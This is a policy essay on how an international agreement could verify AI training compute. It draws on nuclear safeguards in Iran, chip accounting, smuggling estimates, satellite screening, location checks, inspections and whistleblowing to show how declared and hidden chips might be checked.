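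Many of the proposed rules also refer to compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a certain number of operations (single additions or multiplications). The limits range from 10²⁴ operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to 10²⁷ in two others. Other possible rules would require safety tests before a company releases a model.

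### What a declaration would contain

Baker and colleagues describe a system in which anyone who owns or uses thousands of high-end AI chips would have to report what they own and what they do with it. For example, a company might declare a data centre's location, its 100,000 chips and a 60-day training run, and submit the code, the data and the finished model. That data centre and its chips would be declared compute, while a second data centre that the company failed to report would be undeclared compute.

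Much of this information is more sensitive than anything in a uranium account. A rival that obtained a model's weights, the numbers set in training, could run the model. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier examine declarations on computers that both sides guard, and learn little more than whether the company complied.

### Correctness and completeness for chips

Baker and colleagues started from the Agency's two terms and ended up with four checks.

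| What the verifier checks | The Agency's term | A violation with chips | The nearest case in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared uses took place as reported | Correctness | A company gives a false account of how it trained a model | Iran declared uranium lost that it had used in experiments |
| Declared uses obey the rules | None; the authors added this check | A company openly reports a model that skipped a required safety test | Iran openly continued enrichment after the Security Council ordered it to stop |
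| Known clusters have no large unreported uses | Completeness | A company runs a secret training job in a declared data centre | Iran irradiated unreported uranium in the inspected Tehran reactor |
| There are no unreported clusters | Completeness | A state leaves a data centre out of its declaration | Iran hid the laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad |

The check for unreported clusters covers both chips hidden in a data centre that inspectors already visit and chips kept somewhere else. In the first case, the chips might be in a closed-off part of the site, much as Iran's laboratories stood next to the Tehran reactor. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms during construction, as the Agency does when it verifies a plant's design. In the second case, there is no declared building to inspect.

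A state that wants to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to get past. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false reports, 90% of secret jobs in declared data centres and 20% of hidden clusters. A careful violator would build a hidden cluster, so the verifier's chance of catching it would be about 20%. Catching 99% of false reports instead of 95% would make no difference. A state could also divide a prohibited job between a declared and a hidden cluster so that neither part looked large. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check well below the overall limit.

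Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on keeping monitored chips within the rules than on finding chips outside the system. Yet they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as the compute needed for advanced models falls.

### How a verifier could check a training run

Training starts with a model whose weights are more or less random. The computer processes data in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one, and the developer periodically saves a snapshot called a checkpoint. To check a declared run, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next with the declared code and data, and checks whether the resulting weights roughly match the second checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes how the results are rounded.

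The verifier can repeat a random sample of the run's segments. If the company has invented 50 of 1,000 segments, the verifier must repeat 45 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one invented segment, according to the formula the Agency uses for sampling cans of plutonium. This would take 4.5% as much computing as the original run.

Sampling works less well against a company that splices together two genuine runs, since only the segment at the join is false. The verifier would have a 4.5% chance of picking that segment, so it would need tests that use less computing and can be run on every segment. A company might also submit code that copies in finished weights while appearing to train them. Baker and colleagues list several defences, such as requiring a random order for the data and checking that each checkpoint has memorised the most recent data unusually well. A random order is impossible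 when a model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale.

A verifier could look for secret jobs in a declared data centre by monitoring the network. A device that copied everything passing through a server at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A device there would compute a short fingerprint of all the traffic and record the time. If the verifier later asked, the company would have to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic with those fingerprints. The paper excludes undeclared compute from its scope.

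The verifier could also draw up something like a material balance for computing time:

**chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)**

Suppose electricity meters show that 100,000 chips ran for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The company declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved 40% of this peak, the run accounts for about 69 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total. If they achieved 50%, it accounts for only about 56 million. The remaining 16 million would be enough for a secret run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30 times the strictest proposed limit.

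The verifier cannot work out the share of peak performance from an electricity meter. Baker and colleagues write that it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A cautious verifier would assume that the company uses its chips efficiently, so an honest but inefficient company might struggle to explain a quarter of its computing time. Inspectors at a nuclear fuel plant have a similar problem with uranium that stays behind in the pipes.

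If a declared run passed all these tests, the verifier could be fairly confident that the model came from the declared code and data, and that the data centre had no time left for another large job. No one can promise this today. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most of the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. According to the 2025 draft agreement, verifiers would probably have to stay on site continuously at first, or have the chips switched off. Even perfect tests would only cover the chips a company had declared.

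### Fifty thousand chips outside the declaration

Imagine that a country declares a million AI chips, and the verifier confirms every job they run. The country has another 50,000 chips in a data centre it has not declared, just under 5% of its total. Each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. In 90 days, they perform:

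**50,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations**

This is enough to train a very capable model by the standards of late 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could have used more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. In three months, the hidden data centre could therefore do more computing than most of this year's Claude models took to train, and about a third as much as the largest known run.

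The country might not get an equally good model. Developers use a lot of computing on experiments before a final training run, and Anthropic's methods and data are not public. A country with worse methods would get a worse model from the same number of operations.

A training run on the hidden chips would quickly exceed the strictest limits. Together the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours and 10²⁵ in just under six days, but would take about 19 months to pass 10²⁷. A higher limit would therefore give the verifier more time to find the data centre, but it would also permit much more powerful models.

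Throughout that time, the verifier's results for the million declared chips would be the same whether or not the hidden ones existed. A clean result should therefore not change anyone's estimate of the chance that hidden chips exist, just as it should not for uranium that a state buys abroad and never reports. A hidden stock of 50,000 chips is plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public information leaves around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips unaccounted for.

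Checks on declared chips could still expose the country in two situations. First, if it had taken the 50,000 chips from a declared data centre, inspectors counting the chips there would find them missing. Second, it might want to run the finished model on its declared chips, perhaps to serve millions of customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier demand a declared training history for every model in large-scale use, and this model would have none. Inspectors caught North Korea in a similar way, when its hidden plutonium work left traces in a declared plant. A country that wanted the model for weapons research or hacking could avoid this second risk by running it on the hidden chips.

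### Where the comparison with uranium holds

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is strongest on declarations, because a verifier who starts from the owner's report can find mistakes in it more easily than omissions. States are also likely to be as reluctant to open data centres as they are to open nuclear sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Baker thought in 2023 that states could accept this risk, because nearly all of them had told the Agency where their nuclear energy plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

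This is less reassuring because Iran worries that inspection data could guide further air strikes. A government might reasonably have the same fear about its data centres, especially as Baker and colleagues include cyber and physical attacks among the ways states could enforce an AI agreement.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips leave nothing comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors found at the Kalaye workshop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that no physical trace in a data centre distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing the way enrichment levels distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material. If the owner had already removed the chips, inspectors might see heavy power cables and cooling equipment, but they could not learn from swipe samples what the chips had computed. Chips are also easier to smuggle than nuclear material because,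 as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips.

A trained model, unlike enriched uranium, is a set of files that a state can copy. The state could move the files elsewhere and dismantle the hidden data centre after 90 days. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related worry that hardware controls may no longer achieve much once somebody releases a model's weights.

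AI chips are general-purpose products as well, so finding a large number of them proves very little. The same chips can train a prohibited model or simulate the weather. The verifier has to establish what the chips were used for, and sometimes whether the owner's account makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that says it spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

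The short useful life of chips partly helps the verifier. Iran stored its Chinese UF6 for eight years and could still use it in centrifuges, but a fixed stock of chips quickly becomes a smaller share of the total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the country's declared capacity grew at that rate, the 50,000 hidden chips would fall from 5% of the declared total to less than half a percent in two years. The country would have to keep smuggling in new chips to stay near the frontier. However, better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models each year, so obsolescence would do little to help enforce an agreement that capped capability at a fixed level.

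The other two differences favour the verifier more clearly. Iran could mine its own uranium and have centrifuge parts made in domestic workshops. Hardly any state could make its own advanced AI chips in secret, because production depends on a few companies, including ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Chips also need power while they are working, whereas stored uranium needs none. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100 chips need 10 megawatts, so the hidden data centre would draw about 50 megawatts day and night.

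### Whether the comparison misleads

Some researchers think these differences make the nuclear system a poor guide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that the parallels are real, but points out that governments took decades to build the nuclear system and left significant gaps in it, while AI is advancing too fast for them to wait that long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* says scholars increasingly recognise that traditional institutions and verification methods may not work for AI. An "IAEA for AI" would also lack the kind of evidence that swipe samples gave the Agency in Iran, though a government building one might expect it.

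*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the comparison, arguing that AI training resembles uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and both take place at sites outsiders can detect. Its example is Amazon's 960-megawatt data centre campus next to a nuclear power plant.

This reply is persuasive about the supply of chips and the very largest sites, but weaker on the hidden data centre in the example, which would need only about a twentieth of that campus's power. The critics have the better argument about what inspectors could learn at a site. The samples from Kalaye still contained uranium after a six-month delay, whereas in that time the operators of a data centre could remove the chips and move the finished model elsewhere on a drive.

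## How an AI agreement could look for undeclared computing

In the last example, a verifier confirmed every job on a million declared chips and learned nothing about 50,000 others. To find those, it would need evidence from outside the declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and groups them by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, its approval, or rules about advanced hardware. A verifier using methods that need no access may find out where to look even if the country objects, but it still needs the country's permission to enter a building.

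### Counting chips from the factory

Few factories make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could record each chip as it leaves the factory and try to account for it afterwards. For a country that makes its own chips, the calculation resembles a material balance:

**chips unaccounted for = made − exported − retired − declared**

A country that buys its chips abroad would start from its imports instead. These are the accounts of an invented country, with the standard deviation of the likely error in each figure:

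| Entry | Chips | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Exported | 1,150,000 | 23,000 |
| Retired | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Declared | 640,000 | 6,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 60,000 | about 43,000 |

The 60,000 missing chips are 1.4 standard deviations from zero, so inspectors using the IAEA's usual test would accept the shortfall. The true number missing could plausibly be anything from zero to about 145,000. These accounts could come from an honest country with untidy records or from one hiding enough chips to nearly fill three data centres of 50,000 chips each.

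A verifier could do much better than this, because each chip can carry a serial number. As in a store of nuclear fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero. The errors in the table come from poor records, for example at companies that threw out old servers without noting which chips were inside. Owners could also easily falsify retirement records, much as Iran wrote off uranium that it had used in experiments. If inspectors checked serial numbers and watched the destruction of retired chips, they would know which chips were missing and who had last reported them, but not where they were.

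The verifier would also have to weight chips by performance, much as the Agency sets a lower threshold for highly enriched uranium than for natural uranium. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s. If the 60,000 missing chips were TPUs like these, they would have the computing power of 150,000 H100s.

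### What the evidence on smuggling shows

No verifier keeps such accounts today, but American export controls offer a partial test because they have restricted which chips China may buy since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling.

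Trade statistics give some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Agency makes the same kind of comparison when it checks an exporter's report against the importing state's. A gap can have innocent causes, since customs offices may classify or date the same shipment differently, but $3.2 billion is a lot to explain that way.

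Other estimates vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100, the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, this would be about 1.5 million chips. The two figures differ by a factor of 15, partly because the first covers chips for sale on a single date and the second covers all the chips that arrived.

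For a verifier, the absolute number of smuggled chips matters more than their share of Nvidia's sales, and 660,000 H100s would fill the hidden data centre in the example 13 times over. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia dismissing smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", which may be fair as a share of its sales.

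Two American prosecutions suggest how chips can disappear from the records. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro with helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and accused the group of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced a separate indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). These are still allegations, but if the first is true, inspectors who count chips will have to switch some of them on, just as nuclear inspectors measure the radiation from a can instead of relying on its label.

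Many of the smuggled chips might not count as undeclared under an agreement, because China has never promised to report its chips to a verifier and might declare them if it joined. Still, the evidence shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear from a supplier's records while a powerful government is trying to track them. It also shows that outsiders can trace some of the routes the chips took. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three likely routes into China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

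### Looking for power, heat and construction

A verifier that knows chips are missing could look for the building that holds them. Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and heat sensors can pick up warm exhaust air, since a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Grid operators' records may show a large new customer. The verifier can use this evidence to draw up a list of candidate buildings.

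Screening for hidden data centres could produce a long list of suspect buildings. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that use as much electricity as a mid-sized data centre, and three of them are hidden data centres. A screening method flags 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it would flag about 103 buildings, of which about 100 would be factories, cold stores or ordinary data centres. Inspectors would have to visit them or find another way to narrow the list, such as checking which owners had links to the company that last reported the missing chips.

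It is uncertain how small a site a verifier could find this way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so a verifier may need to monitor even fairly small data centres. At one kilowatt per chip, such a site would draw about 5 megawatts, as much as roughly 4,000 American homes. A factory can easily use that much. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats the smallest run that a verifier must detect as something governments would have to negotiate, because the instruments only limit what can be detected.

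Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, and Baker and colleagues give satellite images only a supporting role. Fordow is a good reason to agree with them, because satellite images of the tunnelling there did not reveal its purpose.

### Asking a chip where it is

Chips could also help verify their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip appear further away, but not closer. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

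Scher and Thiergart list as advantages that inspectors do not have to enter the data centre and that the owner may have to reveal only a rough location. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the chip's key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. The method also needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

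For declared chips, a location check does roughly what the Agency's seals and cameras do between inspections. It is less useful for hidden chips, because their owner can keep them from responding. The verifier would then know the serial numbers of the missing chips and where each last responded, but not where they are now. This is still a better lead than the Agency had on Iran's centrifuges after 2021.

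Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from China make up almost half of the country's AI computing. One supplier of remote access, the nominally Singaporean company Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two Nvidia customers in the United States had Chinese owners. A state could declare all the chips on its territory and still train a prohibited model on chips abroad, so an agreement would have to make cloud companies declare their large customers as well as their buildings.

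### Getting into a suspected building

Once the verifier has an address, inspectors could look for AI chips there and compare their serial numbers with the list of missing chips. If the agreement requires states to declare every large cluster, an undeclared one is a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to establish what the chips had computed. This would make inspection much easier than at a declared data centre, where permitted and prohibited jobs look alike.

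Past treaties offer two models for such visits. Under the Additional Protocol, the Agency itself requests complementary access and ties the request to a question about the state's declaration, so no government has to make an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which one member state asks inspectors to visit a place in another. This lets a government act on its own intelligence even if the inspectors have no questions.

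Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They write that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They therefore want unusual computing data to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. In their data, inspectors from an international organisation appear in 47% of the multilateral cases but only 5% of the bilateral ones, where the parties usually inspect each other. International inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. On this basis, they propose a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send people to investigate anomalies.

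These figures show which arrangements governments chose, not which ones caught violators. The automatic trigger is still a good idea because it addresses a real political obstacle. But it would have to cope with false alarms, which made up 100 of the 103 flagged buildings in the screening example. States would probably bargain hard over how sensitive to make it. A trigger also wouldn't get inspectors into a site. In 2020 the Agency didn't need an accuser to request access to two places in Iran, but it still waited seven months.

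A delay like that would matter more for AI, because the owner could empty the building and leave little evidence behind. Inspections at short notice would help prevent this. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 50,000 chips would fill more than 6,000 servers, which would be hard to remove in a day.

The inspectorate would also need people with AI expertise, who could be hard to hire on an inspector's salary. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A shortage of experts might hurt the search for hidden sites least, because checking serial numbers in a suspicious warehouse requires much less expertise than judging a training run.

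### Tips from spies and staff

The first leads to Natanz came from an opposition group, and intelligence services provided the first leads to several later sites. Baker and colleagues want an AI agreement to plan for such sources. Three of their six layers of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. States could set up a whistleblower programme with little new technology. It would need a confidential channel to the verifier, protection from the whistleblower's own government, and rules that limit reports to possible violations of the agreement.

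How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic, because a government would choose staff it trusted and could threaten all of them at once. Iran's centrifuge programme ran for 17 years before anyone exposed it publicly.

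Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's consent, but other governments may be unable to check what they report. Iran objected in 2020 that the IAEA was relying on material from a hostile intelligence service. An AI agreement could settle this dispute in advance by allowing the verifier to use information from any source but requiring it to find some supporting evidence of its own before demanding a visit. The verifier could also collect public information itself. Krawec describes an IAEA system that automatically gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. A similar public database for AI could add patents and shipping records for computing hardware.

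### Three ways to combine the methods

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues start with the problem of secrecy. They ask what a verifier could do if even armies and intelligence agencies had to show that their computing followed the rules. Krawec has a different starting point, as do Scher and Thiergart.

| Proposal | Main methods | Assumptions | What could start soon |
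|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Track chips and their supply chain; inspect data centres; add location checks, whistleblowers and interviews | Governments strongly want an agreement, and well-funded states try to cheat | Physical inspections |
| Harack and colleagues | Install special verification hardware in data centres; run confidential checks in a data centre that all sides have examined; use national intelligence for the broad picture | Small sites can train together efficiently, algorithms may improve quickly, and agreements may cover even very sensitive uses | Joint projects; rules on data-centre computing only after up to five years of serious work |
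| Krawec | Compare public sources, voluntary reports, and inspections or measurements by third parties | No central body yet has the power to demand reports | A public database |

The three proposals would suit different political situations. Independent researchers could build Krawec's database without any government's permission, but they would have no right to investigate what they found. Scher and Thiergart's inspectors could investigate if governments let them in. Harack and colleagues focus mainly on proving what happens inside known data centres. They think national intelligence can reveal large investments in chips or power but is of limited use for learning what another state computes.

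Krawec considers hardware inventories hard to introduce in the near term because no organisation can compel companies to supply them. Yet a verifier needs the declared totals in these inventories to work out how many chips are missing. It could start collecting public clues about hidden data centres now, but it could not reliably calculate the number of missing chips until governments gave it the power to demand inventories.

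### Secrets, sovereignty and chips already sold

Governments and companies will worry about what inspectors learn. Daley argues that the access needed to reassure one side also shows it how quickly the other can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis of the collected data makes this worse. A worried state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rivals to demand even more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the finding on compliance can be separated from everything else inspectors learn, and so that the inspected state can check what they kept. Daley concedes that whether this would work against a determined state is conjecture.

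Searching for hidden sites reveals less sensitive information than checking declared training runs. Inspectors can check chips' serial numbers and walk through a data hall without learning a model's weights or code, although the locations of the chips would still be sensitive.

Some states may refuse inspections of undeclared sites on principle. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. A government that objects to visits could still promise not to obstruct satellites and other outside observation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises in past treaties, all bilateral.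 These are a precedent for an agreement between the United States and China, but not for a treaty with many members.

Chips that companies sold before an agreement are harder to account for. The verifier would have to start from an inventory it could not fully check, as the Agency did in South Africa. A hidden stock would matter somewhat less over time as it became a smaller share of the country's growing total, but its owner could keep using it.

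### Many small sites and better algorithms

A state could spread the 50,000 hidden chips over ten sites of 5,000. Harack and colleagues assume that training across several sites will lose little efficiency, so this is a serious possibility. The accounts would still show 50,000 chips missing, and the verifier would have ten sites to find instead of one. If one large site had a 60% chance of being discovered in a year, splitting it into ten would lower the state's risk only if each small site had less than about a 9% chance. This assumes that the chances are independent and that finding one site exposes the whole scheme.

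Small declared sites could also take part. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model jointly with other sites. The verifier would need access to the chips to install and monitor these limits, so they would work only on declared chips.

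Better algorithms are a more fundamental problem. If the agreement prohibits training runs above a fixed number of operations, each improvement in method allows a more capable model below the limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing used in 2019 to get the same result, so efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a job that takes 50,000 chips today would take about 7,500 in three years, and the hidden site would need 7.5 megawatts instead of 50. These experiments used up to 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than today's large runs, so the rate at the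 frontier could be quite different.

There are signs that progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

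The figures do not show how much of this came from better methods and how much from larger runs. This matters to a verifier because a larger run needs more chips or more time, while a better method may need neither. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then scaled up. This fits the public record and is a good reason not to extrapolate the new rate. Even on this account, some of the jump came from research that would also help the owner of a hidden data centre.

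An agreement could respond by regularly lowering its limit, though each reduction would bring more small sites and ordinary users under the rules. Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks it is a better basis than computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Loss could improve the rules for declared models, but a verifier cannot measure the loss of a model it does not know exists, and would still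 have to count chips to find undeclared ones.

### If access rights began with the agreement

Iran could stop applying the Additional Protocol by sending a letter in February 2006 because its parliament had never ratified it. Inspectors also did not use the Protocol until 29 years after Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force. The drafters of an AI agreement could put the right to visit undeclared places in the main text, so that it binds every member from the first day. A state that wanted to keep inspectors out would then have to break the agreement or leave it, and give up the benefits of joining. That could be a heavy loss if members supplied chips only to one another, because hardly any state can make advanced chips alone.

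Starting early would also protect inspectors' count of chips. When Iran stopped reporting its centrifuge production in 2021, the Agency could no longer track how many were made and could not easily reconstruct the number. If a factory made 40,000 AI chips a month and its government suspended reporting for a year, 480,000 unreported chips would enter the country's stock, nearly ten times as many as in the example's hidden data centre. Inspectors who returned later would have to rely on the factory's own books.

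Permanent rights would discourage governments from refusing inspections but wouldn't prevent it, as inspectors have found in Iran since June 2025. Strong rights might also keep states from joining, which is a reason to start modestly, as Baker recommends. A narrow right that covered only large clusters but lasted as long as the agreement would probably be more useful than a broad one that a government could withdraw by letter.

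Even with such a right, inspectors would have needed another way to learn where Natanz was. A verifier looking for undeclared chips could at least start from a list of serial numbers that had stopped appearing in anyone's accounts.
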